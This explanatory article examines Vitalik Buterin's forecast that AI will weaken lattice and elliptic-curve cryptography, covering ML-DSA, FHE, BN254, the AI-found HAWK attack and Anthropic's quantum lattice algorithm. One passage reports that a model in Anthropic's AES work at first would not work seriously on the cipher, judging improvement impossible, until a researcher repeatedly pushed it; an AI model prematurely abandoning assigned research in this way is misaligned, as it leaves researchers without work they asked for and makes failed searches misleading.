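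Validators sign their votes using the curve BLS12-381. A validator with private key d turns the message into a point H on the curve and publishes dH as its signature. If two validators sign the same message, the sum of their signatures is (d₁ + d₂)H, which anyone can check against the sum of their public keys.

That check relies on a pairing, an operation that combines two points into an element of a finite field. If e is the pairing, G is a fixed public point and Q is the public key dG, the signature S is valid when e(S, G) = e(H, Q). Both sides then equal e(H, G) raised to the power d, and a verifier can compare them without learning d. BN254 supports pairings too, and many zero-knowledge proofs need them.

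Pairings give a curve a second way to fail. They map points of the curve into a finite field, so the scheme is secure only if discrete logarithms are hard both on the curve and in the field. The known methods for computing discrete logarithms work much better in fields than on curves, so the fields need to be large. Their elements are 3,048 bits long for BN254 and 4,572 bits for BLS12-381. An ordinary curve such as secp256k1 can't fail this way, because the corresponding field elements would be about 5 × 10^78 bits long, too long to write down or calculate with.

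This has already happened once, in a mild form. In 2016 Taechan Kim and Razvan Barbulescu published a better method for the type of field that BN254 relies on, and cryptographers lowered their estimate of the curve's security from 128 bits to roughly 100. The next year, the designers of the cryptocurrency Zcash introduced BLS12-381, which uses a larger prime to restore the margin. The estimate for secp256k1 did not change.

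So a warning about BN254 does not by itself show whether wallets are in danger. All three curves have equations of the form y² = x³ + b, with b equal to 3 for BN254, 4 for BLS12-381 and 7 for secp256k1. A weakness confined to the field side would not affect secp256k1, the wallet curve, but one in the curve arithmetic might. The Foundation's exclusion of ordinary wallets is the best public indication of which case applies, but outsiders can't check that assessment without knowing the reasons behind it.

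Buterin extended the concern to validators the same day. He described BLS12-381 as "maybe within nation-state reach, in any case no longer comfortably safe". Halvorsen reports that Buterin based this on unverified "whisper networks" pointing to weakened elliptic curves. He did not claim to have seen an attack or an official finding.

Buterin's post is therefore evidence of what well-connected people in the field were telling one another, and of how seriously he took it. It isn't independent confirmation, because the rumours he heard may have started with the same few people as the ones Schneier heard. But his own position has changed. In October he expected AI to damage lattices and gave no forecast for curves. If he means the same thing by "nation-state reach" as Drake does, he now thinks one of Ethereum's curves may have lost more than 40 bits of security.

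Even then, the consequences would depend on how hard each key was to break. Hundreds of thousands of validators each have their own key, so an attacker who needed a national laboratory to break each one would struggle to forge half the votes. Forging a few would still do harm, because the network fines any validator that appears to sign contradictory votes. The KZG commitments, which also use BLS12-381, are a better target for a difficult attack because a single secret number underlies all of them.

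EconoTimes' *Buterin Flags Nation-State Risk to Ethereum Validator Signatures* (2026) stresses that ordinary payments use a different curve from the validators' one. Holders of ether can do nothing about the validators' curve. Maldonado (2026) reports in *Buterin duda de la criptografía de validadores de Ethereum* that developers have sped up work on a post-quantum replacement but have set no date for it.

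### Whether to name the algorithms

On 3 December, Buterin had already criticised "vagueposting", the habit of announcing that one knows something alarming without saying what it is. He asked researchers to publish their findings or at least name the affected algorithms.

Naming them would help defenders a great deal, because an engineer who knows which curves have failed can replace only those. Without that knowledge, she has to replace everything at once or guess. Soghoian, who writes on privacy and security, fears a rapid version of the upgrades that preceded the year 2000, without the years of planning and testing. He notes that rushed changes can themselves take down important systems. He wants the government to brief academic cryptographers and let them talk. He understands that the people who know now have promised secrecy and risk losing access if they break that promise.

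Anthropic and OpenAI know which of their systems to fix first, but the silence leaves the volunteers who maintain Bitcoin without that knowledge. Buterin seems to lack it too, judging by his reliance on rumour.

The argument for restricting details is that nobody can patch a mathematical weakness. A researcher who finds a bug in a program usually tells the vendor, waits for a fix and then publishes. Here the fix is to replace cryptography across most of the internet, and anyone who had the method before that was finished could use it. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore restricted access to the findings, withheld the methods and exact timing of the discoveries, and strengthened the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

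That justifies hiding the method. There is also an argument, though a less obvious one, for the companies to hide the name of the algorithm. Hostile governments hold back from spending a fortune on computing power to look for a shortcut mainly because there probably isn't one. If a credible announcement said that one exists for a particular algorithm, that doubt would be gone, and attackers would know where to point their models. Prince's advice has weakened this argument by already directing everyone to RSA and elliptic curves, but an exact name would still narrow the search.

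How long secrecy can last depends on how far behind everyone else is. Two companies found these weaknesses separately within months of each other, which suggests that a third could do the same, and the companies acknowledge that "American labs are not the only research labs". Drake estimates that openly available models trail unreleased ones by about nine months. The companies' deadline of mid-2027 falls within nine months of December, but the nine months started when they made the discoveries, and they won't say when that was. Ethereum's validators have no such deadline.

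The government may also restrict the research. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had shut down the companies' AI work on cryptography and proposed rules for any work that continues, including security clearances and giving the agency a "first look" at findings. He thinks stopping such work is unwise and won't succeed. The companies made a similar point the day before the report, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries.

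Drake has suggested that a lab could prove a break is possible without revealing the method. This would be simple for elliptic curves. Independent cryptographers could publicly pick a point on a curve, using a procedure that leaves nobody knowing its private key, and the lab could then publish the key. Anyone could confirm in a fraction of a second that the curve had been broken, without learning how. Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement included no such demonstration.

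## Why Buterin expects AI to weaken lattice cryptography

Buterin's October forecast was about lattice cryptography, which much of the world is adopting to defend against quantum computers. His two examples, ML-DSA signatures and fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), have very different uses, but a fast way to solve linear equations that contain small errors would break both.

### Equations with small errors

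Suppose Alice's secret is a pair of numbers, x = 3 and y = 5, and she does all her arithmetic modulo 17, so that only the remainder after dividing by 17 counts. She could publish three facts about the secret:

- 4x + 7y = 13
- 9x + 2y = 3
- 8x + 5y = 15

Anyone who remembers school algebra can recover x and y from the first two. So Alice adds a small error of −1, 0 or 1 to each right-hand side before publishing. If the errors happen to be 1, 0 and 1, the world sees:

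- 4x + 7y ≈ 14
- 9x + 2y ≈ 3
- 8x + 5y ≈ 16

An attacker who treats the first two equations as exact now gets x = 11 and y = 3, which is far from the secret. The third equation rules this answer out, because 8x + 5y would then be 1, two steps from 16 on a circle of 17 numbers. He can still find the secret by trying all nine combinations of errors in the first two equations and testing each answer on the third, which only x = 3, y = 5 passes.

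The puzzle can also be stated geometrically. Every possible secret gives three exact right-hand sides, which are the coordinates of a point in space. Alice's point is (13, 3, 15). If the attacker plots the points for all 289 possible secrets and repeats the pattern every 17 units in each direction, he gets a lattice, a regular grid in which adding any two points gives another point on the grid. Alice published (14, 3, 16), which lies slightly off the grid, and the attacker has to find the grid point nearest to it.

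Cryptographers call the algebraic version Learning With Errors, or LWE. The smallest version of ML-DSA has 1,024 unknowns and 1,024 equations, modulo 8,380,417. Each error can take five values, so an attacker guessing the errors would have 5^1024 combinations to try, a number with 716 digits. School algebra doesn't help either, because adding multiples of equations together also multiplies the errors until they hide the answer. The matching lattice has about 2,000 dimensions. Researchers have much better methods than guessing, but the best ones they had when they designed ML-DSA take time that grows exponentially with the dimension.

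### How ML-DSA signs and verifies

An ML-DSA private key consists mainly of two lists of small numbers, s₁ and s₂. The public key contains a table of random-looking numbers A, in the form of a short seed that generates it, and a rounded version of

t = As₁ + s₂

This is Alice's set of noisy equations again, with s₁ as the secret and s₂ as the errors. To sign a message, the wallet does the following:

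1. It picks a fresh list of random numbers y, computes Ay and rounds the result.
2. It hashes the rounded result together with the message to get a challenge c.
3. It computes z = y + cs₁. If any number in z falls too near the edge of the allowed range, the wallet throws the attempt away and starts again with a new y.

The signature consists of z, c and a short hint that helps with rounding. Anyone can compute Az − ct, which equals Ay − cs₂. Because cs₂ is small, this rounds to the same value the signer had, and hashing it with the message gives c again. The verifier also checks that the numbers in z are small, because otherwise a forger could find a suitable z by ordinary algebra.

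The random y hides the private key, much as k does in ECDSA. In the smallest version, y's entries range from about −131,000 to 131,000, and cs₁ shifts them by at most 78. The wallet rejects results near the ends of that range because they would reveal the direction of the shift. Signing takes about four or five attempts on average.

NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024) approves three versions, named after the dimensions of A.

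| Version | Private key (bytes) | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Security category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,560 | 1,312 | 2,420 | 2 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 4,032 | 1,952 | 3,309 | 3 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,896 | 2,592 | 4,627 | 5 |

Even the smallest signature is about 38 times as long as a 64-byte ECDSA signature. Category 2 means breaking the scheme should take at least as much computing as finding two inputs with the same 256-bit hash. Categories 3 and 5 correspond to guessing a 192-bit or 256-bit key, respectively, of a good conventional cipher. NIST deliberately avoids a single figure such as "128 bits" because the estimate depends on assumptions about the attacker's computer, such as the cost of memory.

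### The structure that keeps keys small

ML-DSA would be too bulky for most uses if A were a table of unrelated numbers, so its designers built A from polynomials with 256 coefficients, which they multiply under the rule X^256 = −1. With four coefficients and the rule X^4 = −1, for example, multiplying by X turns (1, 5, 2, 7) into (−7, 1, 5, 2). The last number moves to the front with its sign changed, and the others move one place to the right. Repeating this gives all four rows of a 4 × 4 table, so one row is enough to describe the whole table.

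With 256 coefficients, one row takes the place of 256 rows. Without this structure, the same design would need an ML-DSA-44 public key of about 328,000 bytes instead of 1,312. Polynomials also multiply much faster than arbitrary tables. The "M" in ML-DSA stands for "module", the mathematical term for lists of such polynomials.

The saving introduces a symmetry. Shifting a point of an ML-DSA lattice in this way always gives another point of the lattice, which is not true of a random lattice. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of outside cryptographers, notes that unstructured lattices are less efficient but may offer fewer ways to attack them. It reviews a quantum attack, found by AI, that exploits this kind of structure but requires far too many resources to use against ML-DSA.

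Some cryptographers were uneasy about the structure long before that. Daniel J. Bernstein argues on the cr.yp.to blog (2026) that researchers have weakened ideal lattices, the most structured kind, so much that no expert would now recommend basing security on them. In 2012, Vadim Lyubashevsky, Chris Peikert and Oded Regev published what they called "very strong hardness guarantees" for ring-LWE, the version of the problem with a single polynomial. Bernstein points out that their proof assumes that the hardest problems on ideal lattices are hard.

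Bernstein isn't neutral, since he helped design the hash-based scheme that became the US standard SLH-DSA. He is right that ring-LWE would lose its security guarantee if the ideal-lattice problem became easy. But that wouldn't in itself provide an attack, and ring-LWE could still be hard. The criticism also applies less to ML-DSA, because it uses lists of four to eight polynomials rather than single polynomials.

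### Computing on encrypted data

FHE uses the same noisy equations to hide data. Alice can encrypt a 1 by adding 8, about half of 17, to the right-hand side of one of her equations, and encrypt a 0 by adding nothing. If she uses her first equation to encrypt a 1, it becomes 4x + 7y ≈ 5, since 14 + 8 is 22, which leaves a remainder of 5 after dividing by 17. If she uses her third to encrypt a 0, it stays 8x + 5y ≈ 16.

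Bob doesn't know x or y, so he can't read Alice's two encrypted numbers, but he can still add them to get 12x + 12y ≈ 4. He sends this to Alice, who knows that 12x + 12y is really 11. Going from 11 to 4 modulo 17 means adding 10, which is closer to 8 than to 0 or 17, so she reads the answer as 1, the correct sum of 1 and 0.

But the errors have added up too. Each original equation was off by 1, and the sum is off by 2. If Bob kept adding until the error reached 5, Alice would read a 1 as a 0. Multiplying encrypted numbers makes the errors grow much faster than adding them. Craig Gentry solved this problem in 2009 by showing how to refresh an encrypted number. Bob runs the decryption procedure under encryption and gets a new version of the number with a smaller error. The refresh is slow, which is one reason FHE computations typically take thousands of times longer than the same work on unencrypted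 data.

The designer of an FHE system can therefore vary its settings only within narrow limits. A larger modulus leaves more space for errors to grow, so Bob can compute more between refreshes. But with the same errors, a larger modulus makes the equations easier to solve, so the designer has to add unknowns to compensate. Settings for long computations can use polynomials with 65,536 coefficients, each more than a thousand bits long. One encrypted value, which can hold thousands of numbers, then takes up more than 16 megabytes, and Bob's computer has to repeatedly multiply objects of that size. Many of the most efficient systems also use ring-LWE, so they depend on more structure than ML-DSA does.

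If lattices became unusable, wallets could still sign with hash functions, but FHE would have no comparable replacement. Computing on encrypted data depends on useful relations between the inputs, which a hash function destroys. Russell Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich showed in 1989 that the standard ways of building one scheme from another cannot produce even ordinary public-key encryption from a hash function alone. Projects that want to compute on secret balances or votes on a public blockchain would have to give up the idea or trust someone with the data.

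Stronger settings adopted next year will not protect encrypted votes already published on a blockchain, just as they will not protect military messages already stored.

### What a loss of concrete security means

Suppose the number of steps in the best attack on a lattice scheme falls from 2^128 to 2^108. The attack would need about a millionth as many steps but would still be far from feasible.

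Designers can respond with larger keys. How much larger depends on how the computation required for the attack grows with n, the number of unknowns. The attacks in this table are hypothetical, and the key sizes are scaled up from ML-DSA-44.

| Hypothetical best attack | Steps at n = 1,024 | n needed to restore 2^128 steps | Public key at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(n/8) steps | 2^128 | 1,024 (no change) | 1.3 kilobytes |
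| 2^(n/9.5) steps | About 2^108 | About 1,216 | 1.6 kilobytes |
| n^6 steps | 2^60 | About 2.6 million | 3.3 megabytes |

In the middle row, keys about a fifth longer restore the lost security, and most users would never notice the change. In the bottom row, the work needed for an attack no longer grows exponentially with key length, so a longer key slows the attacker only a little. Restoring the old security margin would require a signature of about 6 megabytes for every payment, which no blockchain could handle.

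The 2022 break of SIKE, another post-quantum scheme, was close to the case in the bottom row. SIKE used elliptic curves in an unusual way and had reached the fourth round of NIST's selection process. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru then recovered a key for its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. The attack also broke larger versions, though more slowly, and the designers abandoned the scheme.

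Even a modest loss of security can make a lattice scheme much less practical. ML-DSA's designers can add polynomials of 256 coefficients one at a time, but most FHE software needs polynomials whose length is a power of two. If 32,768 coefficients are slightly too few, the next size is 65,536, which makes every operation take at least twice as long. A smaller modulus avoids this but requires more frequent refreshes. According to CyberScoop, HAWK, a compact lattice signature that an Anthropic model weakened in July, would need keys twice as long, which would cancel much of its appeal.

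A website can switch to longer keys in an afternoon, but a blockchain needs its developers to agree on the change, its operators to install it and every holder to move funds to a new key. CIRG advises anyone adopting the current NIST standards to choose the highest security level that their application can support. This is especially good advice for a blockchain, because it gives the network more time to make later changes before they become an emergency.

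### The case for the forecast

Buterin saw a good chance of serious damage within two years, by October 2028. The forecast is strongest as a claim about the middle row of the table. A loss of 20 or 30 bits would be serious, and AI might cause it by improving known methods, without finding a weakness that generations of mathematicians missed completely.

Human researchers have already made attacks on lattices faster. These attacks depend largely on finding short vectors, the shortest steps between points of the grid. For the leading family of methods, the estimated work in n dimensions fell from about 2^(0.415n) steps in 2008 to 2^(0.292n) in 2016. With n = 400, that is a drop from 2^166 to 2^117, or 49 bits in eight years, without any single dramatic discovery. If AI can do eight years of such research in two, Buterin's forecast looks almost conservative.

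Designers also leave a limited safety margin. Every extra unknown takes more space and time, so they carefully estimate the work required by the best known attack and choose sizes that meet the security target. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes one lattice project that set out to estimate the work known attacks require for this purpose. Better estimates allow smaller keys, but smaller keys leave less margin against a new attack.

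Lattice signatures also had early failures. A speaker on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever says that researchers completely broke the NTRU signatures of the 1990s and that the first secure lattice signature came in 2008, a year before FHE. The speaker adds that cryptographers now understand these signatures very well. Still, cryptographers have had less than half as long to test the secure designs as to test elliptic curves.

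Buterin returned to the subject in early December. According to EconoTimes, he linked new attacks on lattices to AI's progress in multiplying integers and matrices, and said that AI can consider more variables and structures at once than people can. The link to multiplication is the weaker part of his argument, because EconoTimes reports only that the two kinds of progress coincided, and a faster way of multiplying enormous matrices may not save any time at the sizes an attacker uses. Buterin himself said that the overhead of complicated algorithms can cancel out their theoretical advantage. He expects one disruption followed by tougher standard settings, rather than an endless series of failed defences.

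### The case for trusting lattices

The history of attack estimates also gives reason to doubt Buterin's expectation. After rapid gains up to 2016, the figure stayed at 0.292 for years, even though the prospect of a worldwide standard had drawn many more researchers to the problem. NIST and the designers of ML-DSA took those gains into account when they chose its sizes. Perhaps researchers have already found the easy improvements. As with elliptic curves, AI can find a much faster attack only if one exists. Bas Westerbaan, a cryptographer at Cloudflare, made the same point to a forum user in *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?* (2023), but conceded that cryptographers had misjudged how much effort attacks take before.

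Lattices also come with an unusual kind of proof. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai showed that certain random lattice problems are at least as hard as the worst cases of related ones, and Regev proved a similar result for LWE in 2005. A method that broke even a modest share of randomly chosen keys would therefore also solve the hardest cases of the related problems, so the random instances used for keys cannot be an unexpectedly easy special case.

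The proofs protect against a different danger from the one that concerns Buterin. They don't show that the worst cases are hard, and a new algorithm could make all of those cases easier at once. They also lose so much precision that they guarantee next to nothing at the sizes people use. Elliptic curves have an even tidier version of the same property, since anyone who could find a small share of the private keys on secp256k1 could find all of them, but nobody treats that as evidence that the curve will survive AI.

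Public competition is better evidence of security. NIST opened its search for post-quantum algorithms in 2016, received 82 candidates and took three rounds to pick its first four, including the scheme that became ML-DSA. Rival teams had a strong incentive to attack one another's designs, and they eliminated many of them. This process catches weaknesses that people can find within a few years, but it can miss others. The attack that broke SIKE drew on a theorem that had been in print since 1997. AI might be particularly good at connecting an old result in one field to a problem in another.

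Supporters of lattices can also accept Buterin's forecast that attacks will improve and dispute only how much it matters, since the sizes are adjustable. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that stress-testing strengthens the field. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells computing on encrypted data, and so has a commercial interest in lattices, but the record since 2008 supports the argument. The estimated security of lattice cryptography fell sharply in that time, and its sizes are now better chosen. This answer works best where someone can change the sizes quickly. NIST plans to review the ML-DSA standard every five years, so the first scheduled review is in August 2029, ten months after Buterin's two-year period ends, though the agency can act sooner.

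The most practical argument for lattices is that their structure is useful. Dan Boneh, a cryptographer at Stanford, said in an interview in May that he would like to push for lattice-based signatures, according to a message reproduced by conduition (2026). He was concerned that threshold signatures, which several people produce jointly without any of them holding the whole key, would be much harder to build from hash functions. Bitcoin developers were discussing the same choice that week, after Karetnikov (2026), in *PQC*, had asked whether the community should focus on lattices. The pseudonymous developer conduition wanted research on them to continue and listed what they would have to offer, including:

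- keys and signatures that together take up less than a kilobyte
- a way of deriving many public keys from one without knowing the private key
- signatures that several people can produce together
- a way to merge many signatures into one

In an exchange with Duke (2026), conduition wrote that no lattice scheme met those needs yet and that the structure's promised benefits had not led to anything usable. An ML-DSA-44 public key and signature total 3,732 bytes, which misses the first target by a wide margin. A wallet that only signs payments would therefore take on the structure's risks now mostly for features that may come later, whereas FHE already depends on that structure for everything it does.

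## What AI has found about lattices so far

By early December 2026, two months into Buterin's two-year period, AI was publicly known to have measurably weakened one lattice scheme, and it had done so before he made his forecast. The lattice results published since October are more striking mathematically, but none has reduced the concrete security of a scheme in use.

### HAWK

HAWK is a compact signature scheme that its designers entered in NIST's competition for additional post-quantum signatures. It had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic published an attack on it on 28 July 2026. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack with occasional guidance from one researcher. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

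The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert, and mostly advised on keeping the project organised. Several copies of the model worked at once. One dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work.

Anthropic says the result cuts HAWK's key strength in half. For HAWK-256, a small version intended for testing attacks, it estimates that the work needed fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack. Matthew Green notes on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that doubling the key sizes could in theory repair the loss.

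HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day instead. According to the newsletter Qtonic Quantum, the withdrawal came 17 hours after disclosure, but Anthropic had given the designers the attack in June. The Hacker News (2026) reports that they helped verify it. Checking the attack was fairly easy, because anyone can run it on a small key and see whether it recovers the private key. An attack too slow to run is much harder to check. When the same model improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher, two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was right.

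No deployed system used HAWK, and the attack does not apply to ML-DSA or to Falcon, a lattice signature that NIST is standardising as FN-DSA. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, a post for the security company Entrust, calls the episode encouraging because the evaluation process worked. That is fair, since the flaw was found before anyone relied on the scheme. But two rounds of human review had missed it, so passing such a review is now a weaker reason to trust any other scheme.

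The HAWK result came ten weeks before Buterin's post, so it was a good reason to make the prediction but can't count as the prediction coming true. It shows that AI can remove a large share of a lattice scheme's security quickly and at modest cost, without a lattice specialist in charge. It is weaker evidence about ML-DSA, which rests on a different problem that far more people have tried to solve.

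Other models can do some of this work too. In July, academics and Anthropic released CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 codebreaking tasks, according to The Hacker News. Each of the five models tested broke 65% to 86% of the easier schemes and six to 12 schemes at full strength.

### A faster classical attack on paper

The first lattice result after Buterin's post came from OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the company announced on 26 October. Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) notes that OpenAI released a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Cryptographers soon asked whether the new method could also solve the noisy equations behind lattice schemes.

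*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) derives a theoretical attack on some structured versions of the learning with errors problem. The attack runs on ordinary computers, and under certain conditions its running time is subexponential, meaning that it eventually grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for any fixed positive c. The paper, dated 21 November, lists ChatGPT as its author, "with a lot of prompting from Nigel Paul Smart", a cryptographer known for work on encrypted computation.

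The derivation assumes a theorem from OpenAI's preprints. Szeider checked the formal statement that OpenAI had verified in Lean and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, though with a weaker bound that is still subexponential.

This classical attack on lattices, which AI produced within weeks of Buterin's post, only superficially resembles the development he predicted. Smart describes it as a derivation for mathematicians to review, not a practical attack, and can give no key size at which it would beat existing methods. Szeider's calculation shows that the underlying algorithm is an exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory, so it does not reduce concrete security.

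### Anthropic's quantum algorithm

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices containing results that unreleased Claude models found. The main one presents a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. These include some versions of ring-LWE and of module-LWE, the problem behind ML-DSA and ML-KEM. The other three papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices.

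A quasi-polynomial attack takes about n^(c log n) steps, so the exponent grows very slowly with n. For large n, the attack is slower than a polynomial one, such as one that takes n^6 steps, but faster than an exponential one, such as one that takes 2^(n/8) steps.

The formulas in this table are invented to show the pattern. In them, n is the number of coefficients in each polynomial. The factor of 20 puts the middle column above 2^1000 steps at n = 256, the value ML-DSA uses.

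| n | Polynomial: n^6 | Quasi-polynomial: n^(20 log₂ n) | Exponential: 2^(n/8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^48 | 2^1,280 | 2^32 |
| 1,024 | 2^60 | 2^2,000 | 2^128 |
| 65,536 | 2^96 | 2^5,120 | 2^8,192 |
| 1,048,576 | 2^120 | 2^8,000 | 2^131,072 |

At n = 1,024, the quasi-polynomial attack is much slower than the exponential one. By n = 65,536 it is much faster, though both are still impossible to carry out. The larger sizes in the table matter to a theorist comparing the attacks, but someone choosing a signature scheme needs the smaller sizes at the top.

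Anthropic's algorithm is of this kind. CIRG, which reviewed the papers, estimates that the algorithm would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to attack the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. If every atom in the observable universe had performed a billion operations a second since the Big Bang, the total would be about 2^354.

*Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the work weakens the mathematics behind two standards "only slightly". This blurs the distinction between enormous keys, where the result greatly changes what researchers believe, and present keys, where it leaves the available attacks unchanged.

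Anthropic's algorithm also differs from the weakening Buterin had in mind because it needs a quantum computer, and his October post was about a danger that could arise without one. Even if the algorithm ran millions of times faster, it would still be useless on a rented cluster of graphics processors. A large quantum computer would break today's wallet signatures with far fewer resources, so a holder who had moved from ECDSA to ML-DSA would still be better off.

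A practical quantum attack would still defeat the purpose of adopting lattices, because the main reason to use signatures 38 times as long on a blockchain is to protect it from quantum computers. The algorithm is therefore relevant to Buterin's advice to prefer hashes, even though it does not fulfil his forecast about concrete security.

Claims of fast quantum attacks on lattices have a poor record. In April 2024 Yilei Chen announced one, and other researchers found a fatal error within eight days. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) describes another, made by a human researcher this summer. By 15 August Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry had shown that the algorithm itself could not work. Anthropic's result is much better supported because its proofs are machine-checked in Lean, as The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking'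 discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

### What the reviewers concluded

Anthropic shared the papers with several members of CIRG on 16 November, two weeks before publication. The group concluded that the attack falls far short of compromising ML-KEM or ML-DSA and that organisations should continue moving to post-quantum cryptography. Organisations that delay would keep relying on older systems that a much smaller quantum computer could break.

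CIRG also thinks it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack in the near future. Their importance depends on whether they reduce the computation needed at practical sizes or only improve the formula for very large ones. Another AI discovery shows how quickly such formulas can change. OpenAI's method for multiplying large integers is dated 23 September, and by 7 December Buterin, writing as vitalik.eth (2026), had reported in *What AI math is like* that it was no longer the best. The method was also still "galactic", the term he and CIRG use for algorithms that are worthwhile only at absurdly large sizes.

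ML-DSA gets some protection from how it scales to higher security levels. Its stronger versions use more polynomials, but each polynomial still has 256 coefficients. Anthropic's algorithm gains its advantage as the polynomials get longer, and its running time rises steeply with their number. This is a specific reason for CIRG's advice to choose the highest security level an application can support.

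The group's other recommendations aim to avoid dependence on one kind of mathematics. It encourages hybrids, which combine schemes with different foundations, and systems whose operators can replace a scheme quickly. It also wants NIST to standardise more diverse designs, even if they are less efficient.

On 3 December, after making its own assessment of Anthropic's results, NIST (2026) expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards. In the same statement, it told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to those standards, starting with high-risk and critical systems. It also said that it and other cryptographers urgently need to reconsider their existing projections, given what AI can now do. NIST's assessment agrees with CIRG's, but CIRG's figures are the better evidence because NIST's statement includes no cost estimate.

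A third assessment, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), was written for the security firm Trail of Bits. It advises anyone already using ML-KEM, ML-DSA or FN-DSA to do nothing for now, because a hurried change of keys is more likely to cause harm. Buterin had given wallet owners similar advice in October.

The security of widely used software depends on these assessments being right. Chrome, Safari and most web servers support ML-KEM, and Signal and iMessage use it to protect messages. ML-DSA is less widespread, but some organisations have begun to sign software and certificates with it. The same firm sees no reason to think the new algorithms weaken any of these uses in practice.

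### Evidence in favour of lattices

Anthropic also looked for better attacks. According to CIRG, it reported no improvement in classical attacks on any mainstream lattice system, structured or unstructured, and no improvement in quantum attacks on unstructured ones. The classical result is the most direct public evidence against Buterin's forecast, because reducing the concrete security of ML-DSA on today's computers would require a better classical attack.

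How much a failed search counts as evidence depends on how much effort went into it. In Anthropic's work on AES, the model at first would not work seriously on the cipher because it considered an improvement impossible. It found a better attack only after a researcher repeatedly told it to look for something new. So when a model finds nothing, there may be nothing to find, or the search may have ended too early. CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. With those details, a failed search could become fairly strong evidence.

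*AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's announcement. In it, Anthropic said it had tested whether the quantum algorithm could be extended into a practical threat to widely deployed schemes, and that it could not. The company still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest public-key algorithms available. But it wrote that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", while the other three papers raise its confidence in unstructured ones.

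Buterin's October post referred to lattices in general, but the November papers suggest that the risk is concentrated in structured lattices. Someone who accepts his concern could therefore use either a hash-based scheme or, if the size is acceptable, an unstructured lattice scheme. In their smallest versions, FrodoKEM, an unstructured alternative to ML-KEM, has a public key of 9,616 bytes, and ML-KEM has one of 800 bytes. A web server can handle the larger key more easily than a blockchain can.

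### Encrypted computation

Buterin's other example was fully homomorphic encryption (FHE). CIRG's assessment doesn't mention it, and NIST's confidence covers only its own standards, none of which is for FHE. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much computation Anthropic's algorithm would need to attack FHE systems at the settings they use.

FHE may be more exposed than ML-DSA. Many FHE systems use ring-LWE with a single polynomial, and according to CIRG's formula, the algorithm needs the least computation when there are fewest polynomials. FHE's polynomials are also much longer, and the new algorithm improves relative to older attacks as length increases.

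Yet most of the extra length only makes up for a larger modulus, so the best older attack on a system with 65,536 coefficients may still take only about 2^128 steps. The new algorithm would matter there only if it took fewer steps, but even n^(log₂ n), without the factor of 20 from the table, comes to 2^256 at that length.

These considerations support opposite conclusions and can't replace an estimate. Ryan stresses that the modulus, the size of the errors and the number of polynomials all strongly affect whether such an attack succeeds. FHE uses a different modulus from the standards and often a different number of polynomials. The classical attack that Smart derived also needs a separate assessment. In its simplest case, the secrets consist only of 0s and 1s. Some FHE software uses such secrets for speed, although the attack is no more practical in this case than in others.

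FHE could also use unstructured lattices, but this would make its already slow computations much slower. The three supportive papers are therefore more reassuring about whether computing on encrypted data is possible in the long run than about the systems people are building now.

### The forecast after two months

Buterin's October claim has several parts, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Part of the claim | Public evidence by 7 December | Result so far |
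|---|---|---|
| AI can seriously damage a lattice scheme's concrete security | HAWK lost about half its bits | Supported, by a result that came before the claim |
| ML-DSA faces the same danger by October 2028 | No loss; Anthropic reports no better classical attack | Open, with early evidence against |
| FHE faces it too | No published estimate | Untested |
| Hashes are a safer choice than lattices | A new quantum algorithm exploits lattice structure, but only at enormous sizes | Some support against structured lattices; little against unstructured ones |

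The failed search is more informative than the two months that have passed without damage, which are weak evidence about the full 24. Someone who gave ML-DSA a 50% chance of serious damage by October 2028, spread evenly over the period, would have put the chance of seeing it by now at only about 4%.

In December, according to EconoTimes, Buterin expected longer keys rather than a complete break, which fits this record better than his October post does. Both lattice attacks from November also illustrate his point that overhead can cancel a theoretical gain. In his 7 December essay, he judged that most of AI's recent algorithms, though not all, are too slow to matter at practical sizes, and he treated the reason as an open question. Later models might remove the overhead if it comes from the way AI currently builds proofs, but present key sizes may be safe for a long time if it comes from the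 problems themselves.

How much his remedy of longer keys would help depends on how the keys are lengthened. If an attack like Anthropic's ever became practical, lengthening each polynomial would add little security. Using more polynomials would add much more, but would also make keys and signatures larger. HAWK's designers gave up even though they had a repair on paper, so a loss of security that looks repairable may still end a scheme whose users need compact signatures.

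Nothing published so far tests Buterin's expectation of a single disruption. For there to be only one, either attacks would have to stop improving at some point or designers would have to leave enough margin for future improvements. A blockchain that can change its signatures only once in many years needs that margin whether or not attacks stop improving.

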